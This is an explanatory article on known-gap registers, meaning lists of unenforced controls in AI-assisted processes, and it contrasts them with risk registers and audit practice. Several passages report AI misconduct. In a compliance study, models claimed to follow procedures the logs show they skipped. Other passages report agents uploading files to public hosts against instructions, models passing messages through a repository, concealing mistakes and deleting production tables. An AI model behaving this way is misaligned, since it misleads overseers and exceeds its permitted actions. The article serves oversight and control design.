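# Known-gap registers for AI systems: recording controls that are not yet enforced and when they will be

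## What is a known-gap register, and when is a control not enforced?

A known-gap register is a maintained list of controls that an organisation has promised or is required to have in an AI-assisted process but does not yet enforce. An AI-assisted process is work in which an AI system does or drafts part of a task and people or other software do the rest. Each entry in the register names an owner, a planned closure (the change that will end the gap, with a target date) and a test for whether the gap has closed. An organisation can keep the register private, but the fuller version of the idea is a register that outsiders can read.

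"Known-gap register" is not an established term, and no standard appears to define it, but the practice is older and has other names. The US Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires the head of every federal agency to report each year on the agency's internal controls. According to a circular from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB (2026)), the agency head must either state that the controls are adequate or report the weaknesses with a plan and schedule for correcting them. One such list, the Department of Justice's *Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act Corrective Action Reports for Fiscal Year 2001*, includes both computer security and prison crowding. Federal agencies also keep plans of action and milestones for their security weaknesses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026)) proposes something similar for AI coding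 agents, a lasting record of weak points in how companies set them up.

What belongs in the register depends on what counts as a control. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a control very broadly in its glossary as a measure that modifies risk, including any process, policy, device or practice. By that definition, a sentence in a staff manual is already a control, because some staff will read it and follow it. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the AI governance software vendor Credo AI, set a stricter standard. They break each control into tasks that should be "concrete and auditable", so that the finished tasks are evidence that the control is in place.

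Neither definition settles whether a control still works when someone does not want to comply, so a narrower one is needed. An enforced control works whether or not the person or AI system it binds chooses to comply, and there is evidence that it works. A gap is a control that the organisation has stated or must have, but does not yet enforce in full. A sensible measure that nobody has promised or required is therefore not a gap, even if the process might need it.

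### A rule that exists and a button that ignores it

Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI model to draft replies to applicants, and a caseworker sends them. The office manual requires the caseworker to read every draft first, but the send button works on drafts that nobody has opened. If a draft gives the wrong deadline for an appeal and the caseworker sends it unread, the applicant may lose the right to appeal.

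Every caseworker in the office knows the rule that drafts must be read before they go to applicants, but it is still a gap because following it depends on each caseworker's decision each time. The register entry would record whether the software and procedure enforce the rule, so it would be correct even if the staff read every draft, as perhaps they do. It would not be a criticism of them, though a supervisor might take it as an insult. The entry would start to matter when a new colleague arrived or the queue doubled.

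### Four degrees of enforcement

The office could put the same rule into effect in four ways. They differ in how much has to go wrong before an unread letter reaches an applicant.

A single lapse is enough to defeat a rule in a manual. A caseworker might fail to follow it because they are behind on a Friday afternoon, or because they have seen four hundred good drafts in a row and have stopped expecting a bad one. Nothing in the process would reveal the lapse.

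The office might move the rule from the manual into the standing instructions that the model receives with every case, telling it to mark no draft as ready until the caseworker confirms having read it. The rule then fails if the model skips the step once, or if the caseworker types "read" without reading. It can fail even when the model follows the instruction exactly, because the model does not control the send button. Instructions are better suited to rules about the model's own work, such as opening the applicant's case file before drafting, but these rules still depend on the model's compliance, much as the manual depends on the caseworker's.

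A check after the fact makes it harder to hide that a rule was broken, but the rule is still just as easy to break. Suppose a supervisor compares the record of opened drafts with the record of sent letters every Monday. One careless caseworker can still send an unread letter, and the applicant may miss a deadline before a corrected letter arrives on Tuesday. The breach will go unnoticed only if the log is incomplete or the supervisor skips a week. Auditors call this a detective control, and OMB gives log monitoring and accounting reconciliation as examples. OMB asks managers to put preventive controls first where they can, and to strengthen detective controls where prevention is not feasible. The Monday review may itself be an enforced control if it happens every week regardless of what anyone prefers, but the rule that caseworkers read drafts before sending them is still not enforced. Salomon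 and colleagues make a similar point about coding agents, where better observation can help an investigation without fixing the underlying weakness.

A block before the effect changes the software so that the send button stays disabled until the caseworker has opened the draft. An unopened draft can then go out only if the software has a fault, an administrator switches the block off, or the caseworker finds a way round it, for instance by pasting the text into an ordinary email. Salomon and colleagues call this kind of decision point "pre-effect mediation", and they argue that a reliable block makes it impossible for the agent to produce the effect. They work for a company that develops security technology for coding agents, and their position paper includes no test of the claim. The logic is still sound if the block is reliable and covers every route to the effect.

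Even the block ensures only that the caseworker opens the draft, while the manual requires the caseworker to read it. Someone can open, glance at and send two hundred drafts a day, and Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals decay into "click-through theater". The office could add a delay, or require the caseworker to check the deadline in the letter against the case file. Each addition would bring the software closer to the rule but take up staff time, and neither would ensure that the caseworker pays attention. The block closes most of the gap, but the register should still list what remains.

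### Design and operation

Auditors have terms for these gaps, which come from financial control but could also be used by a city office. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, publishes federal standards for internal control that state and local agencies may also adopt. The clearest definitions are in *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of financial controls set by PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would miss its objective even if it worked as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. OMB adds a third type, a deficiency in implementation, for a well-designed control that the organisation has not put in place correctly.

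The send button can fail in all these ways. Its design is deficient if the block checks only that a draft is open when the aim is for a competent person to verify the contents, even if the software runs smoothly. Its implementation is deficient if engineers install the block on office computers but forget the tablets that caseworkers take on home visits. Its operation is deficient if an update disables the block without anyone noticing, or if a caseworker reads every word but doesn't know the benefit rules well enough to spot a wrong deadline.

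The current manual rule is harder to classify. One auditor could call it well designed, since a careful reading would catch most errors, and look for failures in how people follow it. Another could fault the design itself, because nothing prevents someone from sending without reading first. The first diagnosis leads to training and reminders, while the second leads to a change in the software. The second is usually the more useful starting point, since a gap here means a failure to enforce.

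The PCAOB standard also requires auditors to test a control directly, and does not let them infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a lack of complaints from applicants would not show that the office's rule works. An applicant who receives a wrong deadline has no particular reason to doubt it, and good drafts would draw no complaints even if nobody had read them. To learn whether the rule works, the office has to try to send an unopened draft and see whether it goes out.

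### Models that agree to a procedure and do not follow it

An instruction to a model is not enforcement, though this is less obvious than it is for a manual, because a model does not get tired and might follow every instruction it receives. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models do. In the main experiments, a model had to check fifty files, using one tool that reads a single file and another that processes many in a batch. Shin then compared the model's written reply with the tool log, the automatic record of each tool the model used. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the model claims in its reply to follow the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did. The study included thirteen experiments and 2,031 sessions, most of them on six models from 2024 and 2025.

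The first experiment varied the wording of the request, with ten sessions for each combination of model and wording. The table gives Shin's reported percentage of files that each model read one at a time.

| Model | "Check these files" | Explicit ban on batch reading | Deadline tomorrow | Request from a senior auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
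| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Shin's headline result, that all six models complied 0% of the time, comes from the first column. That column's wording is the mildest of the four and doesn't ban batch reading, so a batch call hardly counts as defiance. The accompanying text does count against the models, because Claude Sonnet 4 replied in all ten of its sessions that it would follow the procedure and never did. Under an explicit ban, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o ignored the ban completely, and Llama 3.3 almost completely.

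Compliance also varied with the kind of task. When the procedure was to record a reason for each decision, the models complied 97% of the time on average. When it was to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, they complied 4% of the time, even though this task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. The low masking rate is worrying for an office that handles benefit files. Shin attributes the difference to training, arguing that developers reward models for detailed, helpful text such as written reasons, while masking adds work that doesn't show in the answer. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not vary the training to test it.

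Two further experiments bear more directly on enforcement. In one, Shin took the batch tool away from three models. Individual reading rose from 0% to about 75%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reaching 100% and Llama 3.3 only 24%. Removing the tool is a block, though an incomplete one. In the other, a single corrective message mid-session brought the model back to the procedure in all 30 cases, but this remedy requires someone to notice the lapse.

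It is difficult to tell from the reply alone whether a model has complied. Shin gave nine volunteers the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions, without the tool logs, and asked them to judge whether the model had complied. They agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority recognised none of the 15 items in which the model had complied. Guessing should have identified a few, so the volunteers were probably leaning towards one answer. None of them was an expert. AI judges did somewhat better, with the best reaching 60%. Automatic scoring of the tool log was right at least 95% of the time.

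Shin also offers a proof that no reader could do the job from text alone, but it is weaker than the experiment. Let *Y* be the model's text and *B* its behaviour. The proof concludes that no function of *Y* carries any information about *D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*], the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict. But it assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*, which is almost the same as the conclusion. It also does not show how much of the behaviour the text does predict. A companion proof that training must produce a compliance gap assumes that the reward depends on text alone, and Shin accepts that it does not cover training that scores the tool log.

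The study has one author and covers five types of task, using models that are now at least a generation old. Newer models may well follow procedures better, but the point here does not depend on the exact rates. Compliance with an instruction ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, the task and a few words in the request, and the replies did little to show readers whether the model had complied. An office that relies on an instruction therefore relies on something that a vendor's update or an edited prompt can change without anyone noticing. If the city office instructs its model to open the case file before drafting, a log entry for the file is evidence that it did so, but a statement in the draft is not. The control would be enforced if the system could not produce a draft without that log entry.

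### Why write gaps down

In 2001, the US government told agencies to list their computer security weaknesses in plans of action and milestones, and it gave two reasons. One, according to OMB's *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (2001), was to help the agencies themselves identify, assess and prioritise corrective work and monitor its progress. Similarly, a manager at the city office who sees the send button listed with the office's other gaps can decide which one its only available engineer should take first.

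The other reason is oversight by people who do not run the process. Nextgov's *Further security guidance given* (2001) quotes follow-up guidance in which the budget office also called a consolidated plan a "management and oversight tool". If the city office publishes its list, a councillor or a welfare adviser can learn that letters may go out unread and when the office has promised to change the button by, and can ask on that date whether it has.

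## How does it differ from a risk register and other records?

An organisation may already keep a risk register, which lists uncertain events that could cause harm, and its managers can reasonably ask why they also need a known-gap register.

### How a risk register works

ISO 31000 is the international guideline for managing risks of every kind. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) sets out a process in which an organisation defines its context and criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, chooses a treatment for each, and monitors and records the results. A revision, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), was at the committee draft stage in January.

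For cybersecurity, NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) turns this process into a template with a row for each risk. Each row starts with a scenario, which has to name a cause and an effect, such as a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages the servers and stops business. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. A companion guide by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, divides a scenario into four parts: the asset at stake, the threat, the weakness that lets the threat succeed, and the consequence.

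The next columns hold estimates of likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two gives the exposure, a figure or rating that decides the row's priority. In one worked example from Quinn and colleagues, a health system holds about 12,000 records. Its managers estimate a 70% chance that a criminal group will target it and a 30% chance that such an attack would succeed, so the chance of a loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. A breach would cost about $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000.

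The owner of the risk then accepts it, transfers part of it (to an insurer, for example), mitigates it or avoids it. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. If it is within the level senior managers have said they will tolerate, the owner can accept it, and NIST then asks only for monitoring.

### One rule in two registers

Take the city benefits office again, with some invented figures. It sends 20,000 AI-drafted letters a year, and one draft in 200 gives the wrong appeal deadline, which makes 100 bad drafts. Caseworkers send a share *u* of all drafts unread. When they do read a draft, they catch a share *c* of the wrong deadlines. The number of wrong letters that reach applicants each year should then be about

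100 × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)].

If the office guesses that *u* is 10% and *c* is 80%, the estimate is 28 wrong letters a year. If one in four of those makes an applicant lose an appeal worth $2,000, the exposure is $14,000 a year. The two entries might look like this.

| | Risk register | Known-gap register |
|---|---|---|
| Description | If a caseworker sends a letter with the wrong appeal deadline, the applicant may lose the appeal | Caseworkers must read every draft before sending it, but the send button works on unopened drafts |
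| Size or state | About 28 letters and $14,000 a year | Not enforced on any device |
| Response | Mitigate, by blocking unopened drafts | Block unopened drafts by 31 March |
| Owner | Head of benefits | Head of software |
| How to check it | Count the wrong letters over a year | Try to send an unopened draft from each kind of device |
| When it ends | Perhaps never, if the exposure is acceptable | When every attempt to send fails |

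The gap entry records that letters can go out unread, but not how often a draft is wrong or what a wrong one costs, so a reader cannot tell whether this gap matters more than the next one on the list. The risk entry gives those figures but does not mention that the reading rule is not enforced. A councillor who saw only the risk entry could easily assume that the rule works and that the 28 wrong letters get through despite it.

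The two entries also differ in how easy they are to check. Testing the send button takes a minute and leaves little room for dispute. The estimate of 28 is much harder to refute because, even if it is correct, chance could produce anything from about 18 to 38 wrong letters in an ordinary year. The office would also miss many of them, since few applicants would complain. No practical amount of counting could test an estimate that a disaster might happen once in fifty years.

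A risk can reasonably stay on the risk register indefinitely. As long as the office sends letters, some will be wrong, and a manager may decide that a small number is tolerable. NIST suggests archiving risks that no longer matter or that mitigation has resolved over time. An open gap is harder to accept, because the office is still telling people that caseworkers read every draft. The office should either get the control working or openly withdraw the promise, unless a named official grants a waiver for a particular case.

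The two records can contradict each other about planned controls. NIST's guidance tells people who estimate a risk to take account of "existing and planned controls". Suppose the block on unopened drafts is in next year's plan, and the office therefore enters 1% for *u*. The estimate falls from 28 wrong letters to 21, although the button works exactly as before. A careful office would avoid this mistake, since the same guidance describes the current likelihood as an estimate made before any response, but it is easy to make and hard to see in a single number. Even a finished control may not work as planned. ISO 31000's definition of a control, which the EU's railway agency ERA reprints in *Control*, comes with a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". In a gap register, the block counts as missing until somebody has tried the button.

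### The critics of scored registers

Few offices have figures as good as the invented ones above. Many rate likelihood and impact in words or on a scale of one to five, then read the priority off a coloured grid known as a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

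A grid with four cells shows how that happens. Suppose it measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. Hazards below 0.5 on both scales are low, hazards above 0.5 on both are high, and the rest are medium. Consider a set of hazards whose probability equals 0.75 minus their severity. One with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65, so the grid rates it medium, and its expected loss is 0.065. Another has a severity and a probability of 0.375, so the grid rates it low, although its expected loss is 0.141, more than twice as much. In this set, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager would do better to rank the hazards at random than to use the grid.

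Defenders of the matrix value it mainly as an aid to meetings. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that it keeps a workshop on track and prompts discussion that can be more useful than the rating, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading results. Others want to replace the ratings with real quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, argues for value ranges and probability distributions. The FAIR Institute, an industry body that promotes quantitative risk analysis, in its comments on NIST's draft, *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, asked for impacts in money instead of the draft's numerical weights. In the final text, NIST prefers quantitative methods where possible. But expressing a guess in money does not make it more reliable. Quinn and colleagues accept that risk analysis without supporting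 data is "little more than a guess", and the $14,000 above rests on two guesses about how caseworkers behave.

Cox's results concern ratings, so they do not apply to a gap entry that records only whether a control works. They apply fully once the office labels its gaps high, medium and low. His point about subjective inputs applies even without labels, though less strongly. Two people can disagree about whether a rule is enforced when the software ensures only that someone opens the draft, and the office can limit that disagreement by writing the test before the work starts. Some critics of the matrix favour something like a gap register. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, suggests spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more on identifying the critical controls and making sure they are reliable.

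Gap registers are more vulnerable to a criticism made by Michael Power, an accounting scholar. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described much auditing as ritual, in which auditors check an organisation's own systems of checking and everyone takes comfort from the result. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) he argued that professionals under pressure to account for themselves increasingly manage the risks to their own reputations. A risk register helps them do this, because an entry shows that somebody thought of the problem. A gap register might help even more, since owners and dates look like action. The office could fill its list with trivial gaps, close them all on time and report excellent progress. It could also shorten the list by promising less. A closure test run by someone with no stake in the result helps against trivial gaps, but it doesn't stop the office from promising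 less.

### Incidents and the conditions behind them

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although they had been told to use only local files. In another, models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository.

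The upload of the workbook was an event, but the agents must already have been able to reach public file hosts, and the only barrier mentioned in the account is an instruction. If OpenAI meant to keep the files local, the gap existed before any agent used it, and a register could have listed it. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch them and because its models had advanced faster than it could have predicted.

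That second cause limits what a register could have done, because nobody can list a gap they have not noticed. Also, not every incident points to a gap. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data, but it is not obvious which promised control was absent. Such an incident may instead lead a developer to promise a new control, which counts as a gap until it works.

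The earliest of the six incidents dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. Under its new procedure, OpenAI says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with more time for complex cases. The procedure covers suspected misbehaviour but not missing controls that no model has yet exploited, and it is voluntary. Earlier in September, while OpenAI was still developing the procedure, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure is limited and that expanding current transparency laws would be a more durable solution.

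A gap can exist for a long time without an incident. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had switched off approvals for their coding agents' commands, in environments with credentials that could reach production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted temporary tables from production systems. The developers had recently created the tables and intended to rebuild them, so no production data was lost, and the company did not count either deletion as an incident. Yet no control would have stopped the agents from deleting a critical table. If company rules required approval for destructive commands, the gap register would have an entry while the incident log was empty. The case is anonymous and does not show how common such gaps are.

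Public incident databases have a similar limit because they record events. The AI-written explanation in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classed the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol as an incident because the harm had already occurred. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an independent tester of AI models, also includes models that cheated on tasks, but these are still events. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, did not track vulnerabilities or near misses. It proposed that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts, along with circumstances in which internal procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". Reporting those circumstances would come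 close to keeping a gap register, but the proposal does not include a date for fixing them.

### Five other records

Four more records overlap with a gap register. Software vulnerability databases list known flaws in products, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores. A model card is a developer's description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. A statement of applicability lists the controls an organisation has judged necessary and justifies including or excluding controls. It comes from ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security, and its AI counterpart, ISO 42001. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers call missing knowledge that weakens the argument an assurance deficit. The table shows what each record, and an incident log, might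 hold about the unread drafts.

| Record | What one entry describes | What it might hold about the office |
|---|---|---|
| Incident log | A harmful event or, in some logs, a near miss | Nothing, until someone notices a wrong letter |
| Software vulnerability database | A flaw in a product | Nothing, because the send button works as its maker intended |
| Model card limitations | A weakness of the model, whoever uses it | Perhaps that the model makes mistakes with dates |
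| Statement of applicability | A control, with the reason for including or excluding it | "Human review of drafts: implemented" |
| Assurance deficits | Something unknown that weakens a safety argument | Nobody has measured how many wrong deadlines caseworkers catch |

The statement of applicability is the closest of the five to a known-gap register. ISO 27001 requires it to show whether the organisation has implemented each necessary control, and a "no" often marks a known gap. But the statement itself needs no target date or closure test, and an office could honestly enter "implemented" because its manual contains the reading rule. The assurance deficit in the last row concerns *c*, the share of errors that careful readers catch. It would remain even after the office fixed the button and closed the gap.

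### Two registers or one

NIST's guidance gives good support to the objection that a gap register duplicates the risk register. The risk register template already has columns for the response, its owner and its status, and a more detailed record behind each row can hold the controls and the completion dates for mitigations. NIST also calls the federal plan of action and milestones "risk register-like". The office could record the missing block in the response column instead of keeping a separate list.

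That works badly when one gap affects several risks. An unread draft might contain a wrong deadline, another applicant's personal details or a false reason for refusing a benefit. These are three rows in a risk register, perhaps with three owners. The block could appear in all three with different dates, or in none because each owner expects another to deal with it. NIST also lets an organisation set a minimum exposure for the register, so a missing control that affects only small risks may not appear at all, even though the organisation has promised it.

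It makes more sense to link the two registers. A gap changes the likelihood or impact of one or more risks, and the office can use its formula to calculate by how much. If the block cuts *u* from 10% to 1%, the expected number of wrong letters falls from 28 to about 21 and the exposure from $14,000 to about $10,400. The office can then close the gap, but the risk stays on the risk register at the lower figure. If the office instead left the button alone and helped caseworkers catch 90% of wrong deadlines rather than 80%, only 19 wrong letters would go out, fewer than with the block. The gap register would not include this improvement, because nobody has promised a catch rate.

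The link is useful only if the estimate includes a number that the control can change. In another example from Quinn and colleagues, several critical systems do not yet support multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. Security leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50% to 70%, and the most likely cost of a successful attack at $2 million. The guide multiplies 60% by $2 million to get an exposure of $1.2 million. But the 60% is the chance of an attack, and the calculation has no separate figure for the chance that it succeeds. Adding multi-factor authentication would make success less likely, but the calculated exposure would stay the same unless attacks also became less likely. The health records example does include a chance of success, 30%. If closing a gap there halved that figure, the exposure would also halve, to between $136,500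 and $262,500.

A small office can keep both registers in one spreadsheet if it records the present state of each control separately from the plan for it, and gives every missing control a test and a date. The office can then publish those rows as its gap register and keep any sensitive estimates private. A larger organisation, where different people maintain the two registers, should name the affected risks in each gap entry and revise its estimates of those risks when the gap closes. Otherwise the risk register may still show a danger that the organisation has already reduced or, worse, a reduction that never took place.

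## What does an entry contain, and when is a gap closed?

An entry should let someone who has never seen the process find the gap, learn who is fixing it and check the fix. Eleven fields are enough. The entry for the send button at the city benefits office might read as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | G-1 |
| Stated control | Caseworkers read every AI draft before sending it (staff manual) |
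| Actual state | The send button works on drafts that nobody has opened |
| Scope | All office computers and home-visit tablets, and every type of letter |
| First seen | 12 January |
| Evidence | A tester sent an unopened draft to a dummy applicant from a computer and from a tablet |
| Owner | Head of software |
| Compensating control | A supervisor compares opened drafts with sent letters every Monday |
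| Planned closure | Disable the button until the caseworker opens the draft, by 31 March |
| Closure evidence | A record showing that the same attempt now fails on each kind of device |
| Expiry of accepted risk | None, because nobody has accepted the gap |

### What fails when a field is missing

US federal agencies have listed their computer security weaknesses in plans of action and milestones since 2001, and auditors have checked whether the entries are complete. These plans cover security rather than AI, but the fields are much the same. TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax agency (the IRS), examined 401 of the agency's entries for *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023). In 74% of them, a required status update or comment on the due date was missing, or the file did not justify a changed date. The auditors picked the 401 by judgement, so the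 percentage does not describe all 12,089 entries that the IRS had created since 2005.

The identifier helps keep two teams from listing the same gap under different names, or from each assuming that the other has listed it. It also lets a risk register refer to the gap without copying it. But it works only if there is one list. MeriTalk's *EPA Failing to Monitor for Cyber Weaknesses, IG Says* reports that one office at the US Environmental Protection Agency tracked its vulnerabilities outside the agency's system.

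An entry has to show the stated control and the actual state side by side. On its own, "Letters go out unread" could be a complaint about lazy staff, and "caseworkers read every draft" sounds like a control that works. The scope shows how far the problem extends. If G-1 did not mention the tablets, the head of software could fix the office computers, test one of them and close the entry in good faith while the tablets still had the gap.

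The date first seen should be the day somebody noticed the gap, because the day of entry can be much later. The IRS gives its staff 60 days to enter a weakness, and TIGTA found that they missed this limit for 1,381 of 4,370 entries. Four of the serious weaknesses that were overdue in 2022 dated from 2017. If a register showed only the latest target date, a gap that old would look new. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, forbids its staff to change the original completion date once it has reported a weakness to OMB. If the fix is late, the entry keeps that date and staff add a new estimate with a reason. This rule also needs to be enforced, as the EPA's inspector general, quoted by MeriTalk, found that the agency's tracker had no controls to prevent or log unauthorised changes to key fields.

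Evidence lets a second person repeat the observation. Without it, the head of software can reply that the button works, and the entry gives no way to settle the dispute. An entry also needs an owner so that a councillor has someone to ask on 31 March, though a named owner with no staff is little better than none. In the IRS's research and statistics unit, only 1.5 employees worked on the technical problems, and 140 of 160 active entries were late.

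Readers can use the compensating control field to judge how exposed applicants are until the gap is closed. If it is blank, nobody outside the office can tell whether an unread letter might be found within a week or never.

A plan to close a gap often fails because it only restates the aim. CMS gives the example of a system whose audit logs nobody reviews regularly. It rejects the plan "Ensure that audit logs are periodically reviewed" and accepts one with four dated steps: check that policy requires the review, identify the system's owner, train people, and check later whether the reviews are taking place. The longer plan is much easier to follow, but each step still relies on people choosing to comply. In a known-gap register, the plan would need one more step, such as having software block the monthly sign-off until someone has opened the log.

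If an entry does not require closure evidence, its owner can close it without showing that the gap is fixed. The evidence should also come from the system itself. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, does not accept the output of generative AI as a factual record of a system's state. By that standard, a model's report that the button is now blocked would not count as closure evidence.

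The last field matters only if an official temporarily accepts the gap. An acceptance with no expiry date can easily remain in force after the official has left and the reasons for it no longer apply.

### A record for AI coding agents

The fullest published design for an entry about AI is the one by Salomon and colleagues, whose proposal for coding agents appeared in August 2026. They call the thing they want companies to record an "agentic posture vulnerability". The posture is the whole arrangement around an agent: its tools, passwords, network access, approval settings and logs. A posture counts as a vulnerability when four conditions hold:

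1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace and govern it.

The mandate is what the agent is allowed to achieve. The company pieces it together from instructions, work tickets, policies and approved exceptions. These sources may support an action, contradict it or leave it unknown whether the mandate covers it. An unknown case needs review and does not count as a violation by default.

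This definition only partly overlaps with that of a gap. Suppose a company never said it would keep its agents away from production databases, and an agent assigned to a debugging task could delete a customer table. Deleting the table would exceed the agent's mandate, so the company could have an agentic posture vulnerability, but it would have no gap because it had stated no control. If a company does state a control and fails to enforce it, that is a gap, but it falls outside this definition when the agent still can't cause a serious effect.

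Their field case is the harmless deletion of tables in production systems. The three developers had switched off approvals because constant confirmations interrupted their work. Reviewers later reconstructed events from the agents' settings, session records and database logs, and concluded that both deletions matched the work the developers had asked for. An alert about either command would have been correctly closed as harmless. But the next task could have produced a different command, which a rule written for the first one might miss.

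The proposed record therefore describes the arrangement and attaches the commands as evidence. Most of its eight fields correspond to those of G-1, but it adds the basis for judging the mandate and replaces the single date with an exposure window. The window opens when reviewers can first show that disabled approvals and access to production existed together, and it ends when either one changes. The proposed remedy is read-only access by default, temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and separate authorisation before any change to the structure of a production database. To close the record, someone has to retest all three developers' set-ups and confirm that the system refuses such a change or sends it for approval.

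A record goes through five steps. The security team first confirms that the agent can cause the effect. It then identifies the agents and systems involved and assigns an owner. Next, it decides whether to fix, reduce or accept the exposure. If it chooses a fix, somebody implements it. Finally, the team verifies the result everywhere the problem existed. It isn't enough to check that one type of command has disappeared from the logs, because the agent may have had no reason to use it.

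Salomon and colleagues hypothesize that this process would lead to more assigned owners, more verified closures and shorter exposures than handling alerts one by one, but they have no results yet. They work for a security company, so they have an interest in the problem. Their one case is based on confidential records and cannot show how common the problem is.

### When only the paperwork is missing

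The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to secure their products and document how they do it. Its main security requirements apply from December 2027. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small Cypriot company, Clone Systems, prepared one product, a security monitor in which a language model chooses how to respond to attacks.

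Six engineers began the work in October 2025. They identified 30 risks, matched them to 65 controls and went through the Act's objectives one at a time. They put whatever was missing on a gap list and gave each item an owner, a due date and a closure criterion. For most of the gaps, the control existed, but nobody had approved the policy behind it, filed the evidence or written down the agreed response times.

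The team found gaps of another kind when it rehearsed reporting a fictional software flaw, one that attackers were supposedly already exploiting, to the EU's cybersecurity agency. It finished well within the 24 hours the Act allows for a first warning. But the account for the reporting portal belonged to a single person, there was no template for telling customers, and nobody had written down how the lawyers would sign off. The team closed all three gaps that week.

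This is one company's account of one product, and three of the five authors work there. It does not give the number of gaps of each kind. Still, its explanation that engineers tend to build controls and put off the documents is plausible well beyond this case.

A register should list missing documents in a separate category. A missing document is a real gap if a law or a customer requires it, but someone can write it in a few days. If the benefits office had eight missing documents and two missing controls, it could write the documents in a week and announce that it had closed 80% of its gaps, even though caseworkers could still send drafts without opening them. An entry should go into the document category only after someone has tested the control and found that it works, because people may say that a rule is followed but not written down when nobody follows it.

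The opposite mistake is to close a gap because a document has been written, even though the control is still missing. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024) re-examined 20 higher-risk fixes from the 270 that the IRS's technology department had closed over four years. One concerned security weaknesses that staff had not fixed on time. The IRS closed it in November 2020 based on an updated procedure and a new desk guide, without proof that staff were fixing weaknesses any faster. Scans from 2023 showed that 14 of 23 items were still not fixed within the 60-day limit (the public version hides what the items were).

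The other 19 fixes were fully in place, and 16 of them worked. The auditors could not test two because the systems were changing. The last fix created a process for recording the risk of running outdated software, and the process existed as the IRS had described it. But the auditors found 939 pieces of software on the network that were near or past the end of their approved life or should not have been in use, and the IRS could produce the required risk decision for only three of them.

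### Finding the gaps

The simplest way to start a register is to read every rule the organisation has made or must follow and ask what would happen if somebody ignored it. At the benefits office, the rules are in the staff manual, the vendor's contract, the data protection policy and the council's approval of the AI system. If the answer is that nothing would stop them, someone should try breaking the rule and record the result. This takes days rather than months, but it tests only written rules. The findings also have to reach the register. In VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), auditors reported that some known deficiencies at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had never entered its gap list (the department disputed the audit's recommendations).

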